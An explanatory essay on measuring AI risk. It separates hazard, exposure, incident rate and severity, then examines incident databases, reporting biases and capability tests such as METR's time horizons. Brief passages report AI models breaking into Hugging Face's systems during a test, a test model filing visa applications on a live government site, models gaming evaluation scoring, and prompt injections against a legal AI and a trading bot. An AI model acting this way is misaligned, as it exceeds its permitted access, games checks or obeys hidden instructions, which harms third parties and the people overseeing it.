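# Is AI risk rising? Separating dangerous capabilities, exposure and severity

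## How hazards, exposure and severity combine into risk

AI risk is the harm that developing and using artificial intelligence may cause people, weighted by how likely that harm is. Examples include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, a chatbot encouraging a user to self-harm, a fraudster cloning a voice and, in the most extreme case, humans losing control of very capable systems. Researchers track AI risk using databases of reported incidents, statistics on how much people use AI, and tests of what AI systems can do.

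People who say that AI risk is rising may mean that AI systems can now do more dangerous things, that more people use or come into contact with them, or that a typical accident or misuse now does more damage. Any of these can be true while the others are false. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) calls an increase in AI incidents inevitable because AI is spreading rapidly through economies and societies. That is a forecast about how much AI will be used, and it could come true even if every AI product became safer.

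*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that incident counts depend on how often harm occurs per unit of use, how widely people have deployed the systems, and how readily people notice and report what happened. The first two factors are part of the risk itself, but noticing and reporting are not.

### The formula

A hazard is a source of possible harm. With AI it is mainly a dangerous thing that a system can do, such as writing working attack code. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for that harm to occur: miles driven, conversations held, computers within an attacker's reach. An incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and severity is the harm that one incident does, in deaths, injuries or money. Expected harm over a period, say a year,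 is then

Expected harm = Σᵢ Eᵢ × rᵢ × sᵢ

The sum is over all hazards i, where E is each hazard's exposure, r its incident rate and s its mean severity. The units are consistent because sessions times incidents per session gives incidents, and incidents times dollars per incident gives dollars.

A dangerous ability that no AI system had before adds a term to the sum. If a system gets better at something dangerous it could already do, an existing term grows. In that term, r rises if a larger share of uses now leads to harm, and s rises if each incident does more damage.

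The number of known hazards is therefore a poor measure of total risk. Suppose a laboratory discovers twenty new dangerous abilities in a model that it never releases. They probably add little to this year's expected harm, because exposure to each is close to zero (staff use the model, and thieves might copy it). Meanwhile, the expected harm from a single familiar hazard can double because twice as many people use the product.

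*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, so that developers could find out what might go wrong with a system before they deployed it. One well-described case can be enough to reveal a hazard, but trends are harder to establish. McGregor gave the example of policing, where researchers had difficulty showing how the rate of incidents was changing. A search of the database for "policing" returned 14 incidents, but there was no measure of exposure to divide that count by.

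The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "hazard" differently from its ordinary sense in its monitor, which collects AI events from the news. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event that leads to actual harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. An OECD hazard is thus a specific event, something like a near miss. The ability of image generators to fake a politician's face is one hazard in the ordinary sense, however often people use it, but each fake caught before it does damage could be a separate OECD hazard. A count of OECD hazards therefore rises with use and press attention, as a count of incidents does. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, make this objection to reading the monitor's rising monthly totals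 as a trend in danger.

### Where the formula comes from

Specialists in natural disasters had to settle the same vocabulary decades earlier. In July 1979 the Office of the United Nations Disaster Relief Co-ordinator (UNDRO) brought experts on earthquakes, storms and volcanoes to Geneva, partly because they were using the same words for different things. UNDRO's handbooks used "vulnerability" to mean the whole of disaster risk, while UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, used it to mean the share of a thing's value that an earthquake would destroy.

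The definitions in UNDRO's *Report of Expert Group* (1979) are close to UNESCO's. Natural hazard is the probability that a potentially damaging phenomenon occurs in a given area and period. Vulnerability is the degree of loss if it occurs, on a scale from 0 (no damage) to 1 (total loss). The elements at risk are the people, buildings and economic activities in the area. Risk is the expected loss, the product of all three. For example, if a hypothetical valley has a 2% chance of flooding in any year, its houses are worth $100 million, and a flood would destroy 30% of their value, the risk is 0.02 × 0.3 × $100 million, or $600,000 a year. If the number of houses doubled, the risk would double too, even though floods would be no more likely. The report's foreword explained the disasters of the preceding two decades in much the same way, saying they had become more destructive because they struck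 ever larger concentrations of population.

Later usage treats exposure as a separate factor. UNDRR's *Disaster risk*, the current UN definition, makes risk a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity, with capacity meaning a community's ability to manage the hazards that hit it.

Insurers calculate a similar product from past claims. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, defines frequency as claims divided by exposures and severity as losses divided by claims. An exposure can be one house insured for one year. In the book's example, 2,000,000 exposures produce 100,000 claims and $300 million in losses, so frequency is 5%, severity is $3,000, and the expected loss per exposure is 5% × $3,000 = $150. Dividing losses by exposures gives the same $150, but actuaries track frequency and severity separately because they change for different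 reasons. Frequency may change because of which customers the company accepts, and severity because of how it handles claims.

The closest relative of the AI formula comes from road safety. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, wrote the number of people injured as

Injured = Exposure × (Accidents ÷ Exposure) × (Injured ÷ Accidents)

Each denominator cancels the quantity before it, so the equation is true by construction. Nilsson drew a similar product as a box whose width was exposure, whose height was the injury rate and whose depth was the share of the injured who died, so its volume was the number of deaths. In Swedish data for 1997–1999, people in cars had a very low injury rate per kilometre but were still the largest injury problem because they travelled so far. Moped and motorcycle riders had a high rate but travelled little. Nilsson complained that a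 chart of rates alone hides how big each problem is.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applies the disaster version to AI safety: Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, where "hazard" covers the danger's severity and prevalence. The paper calls the equation notional, and the multiplication sign means only that the factors interact. It helps sort remedies by the factor they reduce. A chemical company can switch to less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build the plant far from towns (exposure) or give workers protective clothing (vulnerability). The paper sorts AI research the same way. Alignment research, which tries to make systems less inclined to do harm, reduces the hazard; monitoring reduces exposure to it; and robustness, the ability to withstand attacks and unusual conditions, reduces vulnerability. Nobody can put numbers into this version as it stands,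 unlike the version with a rate, which requires data for each factor.

The rate version has no separate variable for vulnerability, the weakness of whatever is exposed. Vulnerability changes r when it affects whether contact with a hazard leads to an incident, as when an attack fails because the target has installed its security updates. It changes s when it affects how bad the incident is, as a seat belt does in a crash. An incident rate therefore depends on both the AI system and the people or machines exposed to it. If a chatbot becomes popular with lonely teenagers, its rate of harm may go up with no change to the software, and a falling rate may mean that users have grown warier. A single change can also affect more than one factor. Driving more slowly, which Hendrycks and Mazeika count as reducing the hazard, lowers both the chance of a crash and the severity of any injuries.

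A more serious limit is that forecasting with the formula requires assuming that r stays constant while E grows. For a past year the formula is always correct, because r is defined as the number of incidents per unit of exposure that occurred. Elvik (2014), in *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk*, argues that the assumption of a constant r is generally wrong for road traffic. Drivers often learn to handle the traffic situations they meet, so the risk per encounter tends to fall as encounters increase, and multiplying future traffic by today's accident rate gives too high a forecast. For AI, such a forecast could be too high or too low, because developers fix faults that heavy use reveals, but fraudsters also improve with practice.

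### An example with invented numbers

The figures in the table are made up and describe an imaginary AI product with a single hazard. Between one year and the next, use quadruples, and incidents become less likely per session but more damaging when they occur.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Ratio | Natural log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (sessions) | 10 million | 40 million | 4 | +1.39 |
| Incident rate (per million sessions) | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.92 |
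| Mean loss per incident | $1,000 | $3,000 | 3 | +1.10 |
| Total harm | $50,000 | $240,000 | 4.8 | +1.57 |

Incidents rise from 50 to 80. Total harm grows 4.8-fold, since 4 × 0.4 × 3 = 4.8.

How much of that growth is due to the extra use? In dollars there is no single answer. Let exposure change first, with the old rate and the old losses, and it adds $150,000. Let it change last, after the other two have moved, and it adds $180,000. The order is arbitrary, so the split is as well. Logarithms get round this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

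ln 4 + ln 0.4 + ln 3 = ln 4.8

The last column of the table shows these terms, which are the same whatever order the factors are taken in. Greater exposure contributes the most, at +1.39, followed by higher severity at +1.10. The lower incident rate contributes −0.92, which offsets about two-thirds of exposure's contribution.

The method works on one hazard at a time. With several hazards, total harm is a sum of products and can't be separated into factors as cleanly. The average rate can then change merely because people have moved from safer uses to riskier ones. A new hazard has no ratio because its exposure starts from zero, so an analyst has to report it separately as an added term.

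### What reporting does to a count

All of this assumes that the true number of incidents is known, but in practice only the recorded number is available. The recorded number is the true number multiplied by the reporting probability, which is the chance that an incident is noticed, reported and entered in a database.

Suppose the reporting probability in the invented example rises from 20% in the first year to 50% in the second, perhaps because newspapers have started covering such incidents. The database then holds 10 incidents for the first year (20% of 50) and 40 for the second (50% of 80). Recorded incidents have quadrupled, although true incidents have risen only 1.6-fold.

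Dividing recorded incidents by exposure can still mislead if reporting changes. Ten recorded incidents in 10 million sessions and 40 in 40 million both come to one per million, so the product would seem equally safe in both periods. But if the share of incidents that people report had risen 2.5 times, the true incident rate would have fallen by 60%. If that share had fallen instead, the constant recorded rate could hide a rise in the true rate. This is why Abraham and colleagues hold that incident databases cannot measure risk without further data on how common the systems are and how often people report their failures.

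The change in the reporting probability distorts the trend here. A low but steady probability distorts a trend much less. If it had stayed at 20%, the database would have held 10 and then 16 incidents, far too few in both years but with the correct growth factor of 1.6. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare periods and put less weight on absolute levels, since a constant bias cancels out of the ratio. For AI, it is hard to check whether the bias has stayed constant, because press interest and reporting laws are both changing.

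Reporting delays also distort incident counts. Insurers set money aside for claims that have arisen but not yet been filed, which they call "incurred but not reported". AI incident databases are missing recent incidents for the same reason. Abraham and colleagues found a mean reporting delay of 170 days among 75 self-driving incidents, so the latest months in such a series will tend to show fewer incidents than occurred.

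Severity data are also biased. According to Mengesha and colleagues, news-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic events, so the mean severity of recorded incidents is likely to be higher than the true mean. If editors later begin to record the small incidents they used to miss, mean recorded severity will fall even though nothing outside the database has changed.

### Total harm, harm per use and the worst case

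Even with perfect records, whether risk is rising would depend on the measure. In the invented example, total harm rose 4.8-fold while incidents per session fell by 60%. Harm per session still rose by 20%, from 0.5 to 0.6 cents, because the larger losses outweighed the lower incident rate. The per-session figures matter to a person deciding whether to open the product, while the total matters to a health service or an insurer that has to pay for the consequences.

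For chatbots, total harm seems to have risen while harm per use fell. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm grew from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, grew from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of bad responses rose by a factor of about 1.7, while their share fell from about 60% to a third. These figures rely heavily on data from OpenAI, which the researchers extended to its competitors. In their error analysis, they gave a weight of 59% to use rising while harm per use fell, and about 10% to both rising. The remainder was unclassifiable. They label the first pattern "mitigating", but warn that the label is compatible with large and growing harm.

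Harm per use also depends on the unit of use. In European figures that Nilsson reproduces, cars have 0.8 deaths per 100 million person-kilometres and aircraft have 0.08, so flying is ten times safer by distance. Per 100 million hours of travel, cars have 30 deaths and aircraft have 36.5, so flying is slightly more dangerous by time. Both comparisons are correct, and measuring an AI product's harm per user, per conversation or per hour could give equally different impressions.

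The largest possible loss can grow while the average loss stays low, so worst-case harm needs separate treatment. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat existential risks, those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, as different in kind from ordinary ones. Most technologies can become reliable enough that the remaining failures are tolerable, but they argue that no level of reliability is enough when a single failure would be final. They measure reliability in "nines", where a process that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 99.99% is four nines. On the simple assumption that catastrophe strikes at a constant average rate, each extra nine cuts its probability tenfold and makes a civilisation last ten times longer on average.

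They also extend their equation by dividing by the "ability to cope", which may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system, and conclude that the risk is then limitless. Division by zero is undefined, so this is better read as a warning than as an estimate. Even without this extension, changes in the risk of rare, severe losses are hard to detect from incident records. For example, one hazard might cause 1,000 incidents a year at $1,000 each, while another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a single $1 billion loss. Expected harm is $1 million a year in both cases. If the first hazard doubles, the increase will appear in a reasonably complete incident database within the year. If the second doubles, to a chance of one in 500, there is still a 99.8% chance of no loss that year. Where losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large events account for much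 of the total, a record without such events is weak evidence that the risk is small or not growing.

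## What incident databases count

Most figures on the number of AI incidents come from two public databases, both of which depend on news reports. Human editors compile the AI Incident Database (AIID). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is largely automated and uses language models to sort news reports every day. The two databases accept different events, treat repeated coverage differently and have each changed over time, so their totals can't be compared with each other, and a rise in either may come from changes in how it is compiled.

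### From event to entry

On 9 November 2026 a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. No one was injured. The city posted a notice suspending the service, and within a week the AI Incident Database (AIID) had listed the accident as number 1825. The accident qualified because AIID covers "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use.

Anyone can submit a report to AIID. A person reviews it, then people and software classify it (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Each incident needs at least one report to substantiate it, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), but a report can be an allegation, which is why many titles include "allegedly" or "purportedly". Later reports of the same event are added to the existing entry. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962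 AIID incidents with 4,743 reports, nearly five per incident, so a chart of reports would mostly show how much journalists wrote about each case.

AIM starts from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The OECD describes the steps that follow:

1. About 1,000 events a day have AI-related tags. A small language model discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or OECD hazards, and a larger one sorts the rest.
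2. The models classify each article within an event in the same way, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
3. Another model writes a title, a summary and other details from three articles in leading outlets.
4. Software finds the ten most similar summaries already in AIM, and a model decides whether the event is new or belongs with one of them.

The OECD counts an event as an incident only if an AI system directly or indirectly led to one of four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human, labour or intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. AIID can therefore list a near miss as an incident, while AIM should list it as a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

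The models apply these definitions loosely. In mid-November 2026, the newest incidents in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included a voice-cloning scam in Greece that failed because the intended victim saw through it, and a Microsoft outage that the company denied AI had caused. The hazards it listed included three that were not near misses in any useful sense: United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, a Federal Reserve survey about financial risks, and a military robot start-up that had failed to pay its staff after its chief executive borrowed company money to buy a house.

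Long-running stories can be counted more than once. AIM collects articles on an event for four days, and the OECD warns that the system will probably treat later articles as a separate event. A fatal crash, the lawsuit that follows and the verdict a year later could become three entries in AIM, while AIID's practice is to keep them in one.

Both databases can also record harms late, because the news reports them late. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined AIID, AIM and a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, and compared the date when each harm began with the date under which a database lists it. Among incidents with both dates known, the median gap was 117 days, and the middle half ranged from 5 to 485 days. AIID's Incident 1824, for example, concerns a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly began in 2022. Prosecutors indicted 57 people in September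 2026, and the case reached AIID's front page in November. A yearly chart would look different depending on whether it counted the scam in 2022 or 2026.

### The latest totals

AIID numbers its incidents roughly in the order editors add them, and the numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. The total was 1,140 in August 2025, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The OECD's AIM is about ten times as large, with about 19,000 incidents and hazards in mid-November.

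AIM's growth rate is less clear. The OECD site showed about 17,629 entries when its newest entry was dated 14 September 2026, but another OECD snapshot, with a newest entry dated 16 September, showed about 17,048. The OECD may have merged or relabelled some records in between. AIM gained about 23 entries a day up to mid-November if measured from the first figure, or about 34 if measured from the second. The OECD's description of its method gives a daily average of 10 in one place and 30 in another.

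AIM's method changed in November 2024, when large language models replaced older machine-learning techniques. The OECD has been relabelling earlier events to match. Until that work is complete, a jump in AIM's figures around that date could be due to the change in method alone.

Allmendinger and colleagues produced a more careful total. They used language models to check whether harm had occurred in each AIM entry and whether AI had contributed to it, and then to group records of the same event across the three databases. They counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from AIM alone, a little over a third of the entries it held at the time. The rest of AIM's entries were OECD hazards, events that failed the check, and duplicates.

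The most often quoted yearly figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report that uses AIID data. It reportedly puts the number of incidents at 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. These numbers are provisional. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, which charts the same database, says that AIID keeps updating its counts for past years and that the true number is probably higher, because AIID relies on media reports.

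### How editing makes trends

Daniel Atherton, AIID's editor, publishes a list of new entries every three months. The ranges in the table come from *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), two later roundups (Atherton, 2026; Atherton, 2026) and one from the AI Incident Database (2026). The last row uses the highest number on AIID's front page in mid-November.

| Added during | Incident numbers | New entries | Per month |
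|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 | 60 |

The table counts incidents by when editors added them, and many of the events are older, so the last two rows don't by themselves show a sudden worsening in mid-2026. Of the 148 entries added from May to July, only 56 have incident dates in those three months. Another 35 date from earlier in 2026, four have no date, and 53 date from previous years, including a wrongful arrest in 2021.

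Backfilling also changes the yearly totals. The same batch contains 41 incidents from 2025 and four from 2024. If the AI Index's 362 was the total for 2025 before this batch, the 41 incidents alone would raise it to 403.

Fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, where AI-generated videos and images circulated around elections. They are included because Atherton saw reports of manipulated media around the country's election, then searched the local press for earlier cases that had received little or no attention abroad. He says such clusters do not measure how often harm occurred in a country or during the quarter.

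The search visibly affected the totals. The May–July batch had 39 more entries than the previous one, and Kosovo accounts for 15 of those 39 and for 14 of the 25 entries that Atherton grouped under political and civic influence operations. A similar search elsewhere might well have found a similar cluster, so these counts don't show that Kosovo, with fewer than two million people, was a world centre of AI-generated propaganda. The previous quarter's entries also included a cluster of this kind, made up of fake medical endorsements and adverts from the Balkans, including Croatian cases from 2023 and 2024.

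The count also depends on how much work the editors can do. In May 2026, McGregor's credits listed one person, Atherton, as the editing team. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a tight budget and more than 5,000 hand-annotated reports. If incidents doubled while editing hours stayed the same, the AIID's count might rise by much less. More money for editors could also raise the count even if incidents did not increase.

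Incidents may still be increasing. The pace of additions has risen considerably since 2025, and Kosovo explains only part of the rise. But AIID does not publish the data needed to separate the causes, such as how many hours editors spend searching or how many reports they reject.

### Incidents as a share of AI news

On AIM's front page, the OECD adjusts for growing press interest by dividing the number of incidents and OECD hazards by the total number of AI-related news events. It notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

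Suppose AIM finds 300 incidents among 10,000 AI events in one year and 600 among 30,000 in the next (these figures are invented). The number of incidents doubles, but their share of AI events falls from 3% to 2%. The share falls whenever other AI news grows faster than incident news.

Dividing the incident count by the volume of AI news removes one distortion, the growth in overall AI coverage. If newspapers doubled every kind of AI coverage, the incident count would double but incidents' share of AI news would stay the same. A falling share is therefore some evidence against the idea that journalists are increasingly preoccupied with AI's failures.

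The share of AI news that reports incidents is a weak guide to safety, because the amount of AI news is a poor measure of exposure. Much of it is about product launches, chip exports and share prices, which create no direct opportunity for the harms that AIM tracks. A stock market boom could lower the share without preventing any incidents. A rising share would not show that AI was becoming more dangerous either, because it could result from investors losing interest.

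The same caution applies to comparisons between types of harm. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and finds that some have a growing share of coverage, some have a shrinking share, and others come and go. Because the shares add up to 100%, a surge in deepfake stories would lower the share of privacy stories even if privacy violations were also becoming more common.

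### One entry can hold many harms

The Toyooka bus crash and the Taiwanese scam each count as one incident. The bus hit a wall and hurt nobody, while the scam allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million). The entries in AIID's May–July batch also vary in how many people they affected. In one, scammers asked a Florida couple to pay a fake vet's bill for their missing puppy. In another, automated moderation on Discord, a chat service, reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

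Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for cases of chatbots and self-harm. The number of matching entries rose sixfold, from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The number of harms they assessed in those entries rose at least 5,000-fold, from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, because some of the 2025 entries described whole populations of users.

Neither figure is a good estimate of the trend. The sixfold rise counts an entry about one person the same as an entry about thousands. The 5,000-fold rise compares a year when the matches covered only individual cases with a year when some covered populations. Presumably, some people were harmed in 2024 but not described in any entry. The top of the 2025 range is also eleven times the bottom, and nearly all of that uncertainty must come from the few entries about populations.

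Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and another begins. AIID has two entries for AI-generated airport videos about Kosovo's voters abroad, one for videos in which the voters supported the politician Albin Kurti and one for videos in which they opposed him. A different editor might have made one entry, or one for each video. Such choices change the total, though they matter little to a reader who wants to know what happened. The total also doesn't reflect severity, which researchers have to rate separately.

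### What goes unreported

Researchers can check the AI Incident Database (AIID) against official collision records for self-driving cars. Few other AI harms have such independent records, so the evidence that they are under-reported is mostly indirect.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and found that 307 involved a total of 21 companies listed in the United States. They read the annual, quarterly and current reports that each company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in the 12 months after the incident. The companies disclosed the specific incident in only 4 of the 307 cases (1.3%).

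Allmendinger and colleagues found much the same in a larger sample. Companies themselves reported 33 of 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. For half of the incidents, the company's filings did not mention that type of risk either before or after the incident. Filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

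These studies show that SEC filings can't make up for gaps in press coverage. Three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involve no company that files with the SEC, and many are scams for which nobody has identified the AI system's maker. The studies do not show how many incidents the databases are missing, because they started with incidents already in them. They also do not show that companies broke the law. US rules require companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a single chatbot failure may not matter much to Alphabet's shareholders.

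More direct evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that other developers then checked their records and quickly found similar incidents they had not previously discovered or disclosed. In October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government website in May and August. Newspapers could not have reported these events while the companies kept quiet or did not know about them.

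McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a firm that documents harm from its own product may be creating evidence that plaintiffs' lawyers can demand in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. The firms that understand an AI failure best are therefore often the most reluctant to record it. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would share incident data with AIID, but concedes that after eight years this has not happened as planned.

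### How narrow the reporting laws are

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, require companies to report some incidents to the authorities. McGregor notes that these requirements cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases.

AIID lists the Hugging Face break-in, a real intrusion into another company's systems, as Incident 1604. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI adds that the public has learned of recent incidents of this kind only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms and the companies that AI agents broke into.

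Even when an incident must be reported, the public may not see the report. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, which, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, is not the same as reporting them publicly. A database that relies on the news could miss such a report.

The United States may soon collect more incident data. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define types of AI incident and prepare for federal reporting. In October a new White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Government agencies also published voluntary guidance on handling incidents during training.

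If these efforts succeed, recorded incidents will probably jump, and most of the jump could come from a higher reporting probability.

### What a raw count can support

Once researchers have removed duplicates and events without harm, a count can set a lower bound on the number of incidents. The 9,001 incidents counted by Allmendinger and colleagues are a reasonable lower bound for the period since 2016, although the language models that did most of the sorting may have made mistakes and some allegations may turn out to be false. AIM's 19,051 entries are not a lower bound, because they include OECD hazards and repeated stories. A lower bound can also rise for years just because researchers search more thoroughly, so an increase does not establish a trend in incidents.

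Databases are more useful for spotting new kinds of harm early. In May 2026, someone reportedly hid instructions in a Brazilian labour-court petition to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. The same month, a user of the social network X reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to get a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. Developers of legal software and trading bots can act on these reports without knowing how common such attacks are.

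Uneven searching matters much less when the entries are used to learn what incidents look like. Atherton's Kosovo entries show the forms political deepfakes took there: airport crowds of voters flying home, television news bulletins, and street interviews with voters. An election official in another country could start watching for these before the next vote, even though the entries cannot show whether Kosovo has more political deepfakes than its neighbours.

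## How dangerous capabilities are measured

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Developers and outside testers usually run one before a model's release, so it can reveal hazards that have not yet harmed anyone and therefore cannot appear in an incident database. However, the score measures behaviour under test conditions, and estimating the expected number of incidents from it takes several further steps.

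### From a question to a score

To measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators choose a set of tasks, decide which tools and how much effort to allow, switch the safeguards on or off, find people to compare the model with, and pick a score that would count as worrying. Each choice can change the result.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitute tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much language models help beginners with biology that has both good and harmful uses, relied on eight benchmarks. Five are multiple-choice, one asks for short answers, and two involve longer work at a computer. Quizzes measure knowledge, which is only part of what a weapon-maker needs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that benchmarks don't show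 whether a novice can get expert-level help from a model and apply it through a long, complicated procedure. Laboratory studies with human participants could test this, but they have been rare, and most have been very small or brief.

Tools and effort matter because a model that must answer in one go will do worse than the same model with a command line and hours to correct its mistakes. Safeguards matter because a commercial model is trained to refuse harmful requests and often runs with separate software that blocks them. Evaluators who want to measure the hazard remove some of these safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's report on the model's testing, describes a simulated covert influence campaign in which Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. That variant was more capable than the older Claude Opus 5 and slightly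 less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from Anthropic's most powerful line. The result is some evidence of what the underlying model could do for a propagandist, but much weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer could get from it.

Evaluators interpret a score by comparing it with a human baseline. The baseline may be the time an expert needs for the same task, or the performance of people working without AI. In the second case, the difference AI makes is called "uplift". Small samples often weaken these comparisons. In the study of beginners, ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, and 47 people with a scientific background did the coding and longer computer tasks, typically one task each.

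### METR's time horizon

The best-known capability measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed describing a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a human expert would take. A model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

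1. METR assembles more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
3. It gives the model tools, adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set.
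4. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring, and correct the results.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which can be written as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical model with a horizon of 40 hours and a β of 1 has a 50% chance of success on a 40-hour task, an 80% chance on a 10-hour task and a 20% chance on a 160-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 10 hours, and a headline that used this figure instead of the 50% horizon would make the same model sound a quarter as capable.

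METR published its newest results on 20 November in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled around every seven months over the previous six years. At the newer rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

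A one-week horizon refers to tasks that would take a human expert a week, not to how long the model can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks of similar length can differ widely. METR reports that GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

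The exact horizon of the best models is also quite uncertain, because few tasks are long enough for them to fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update extended the range by adding much longer tasks, but the lengths of these tasks are less certain because most of their human completion times are estimates.

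Errors in the measured human task times affect METR's time horizons more than the rate at which those horizons grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for such errors and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A constant bias cancels out of the trend, just as it does when the reporting probability is steady. However, the doubling time could be off if METR's stronger professionals did the harder tasks, because that bias might not cancel.

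The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons are now far above that range, so this effect can't explain their latest gains.

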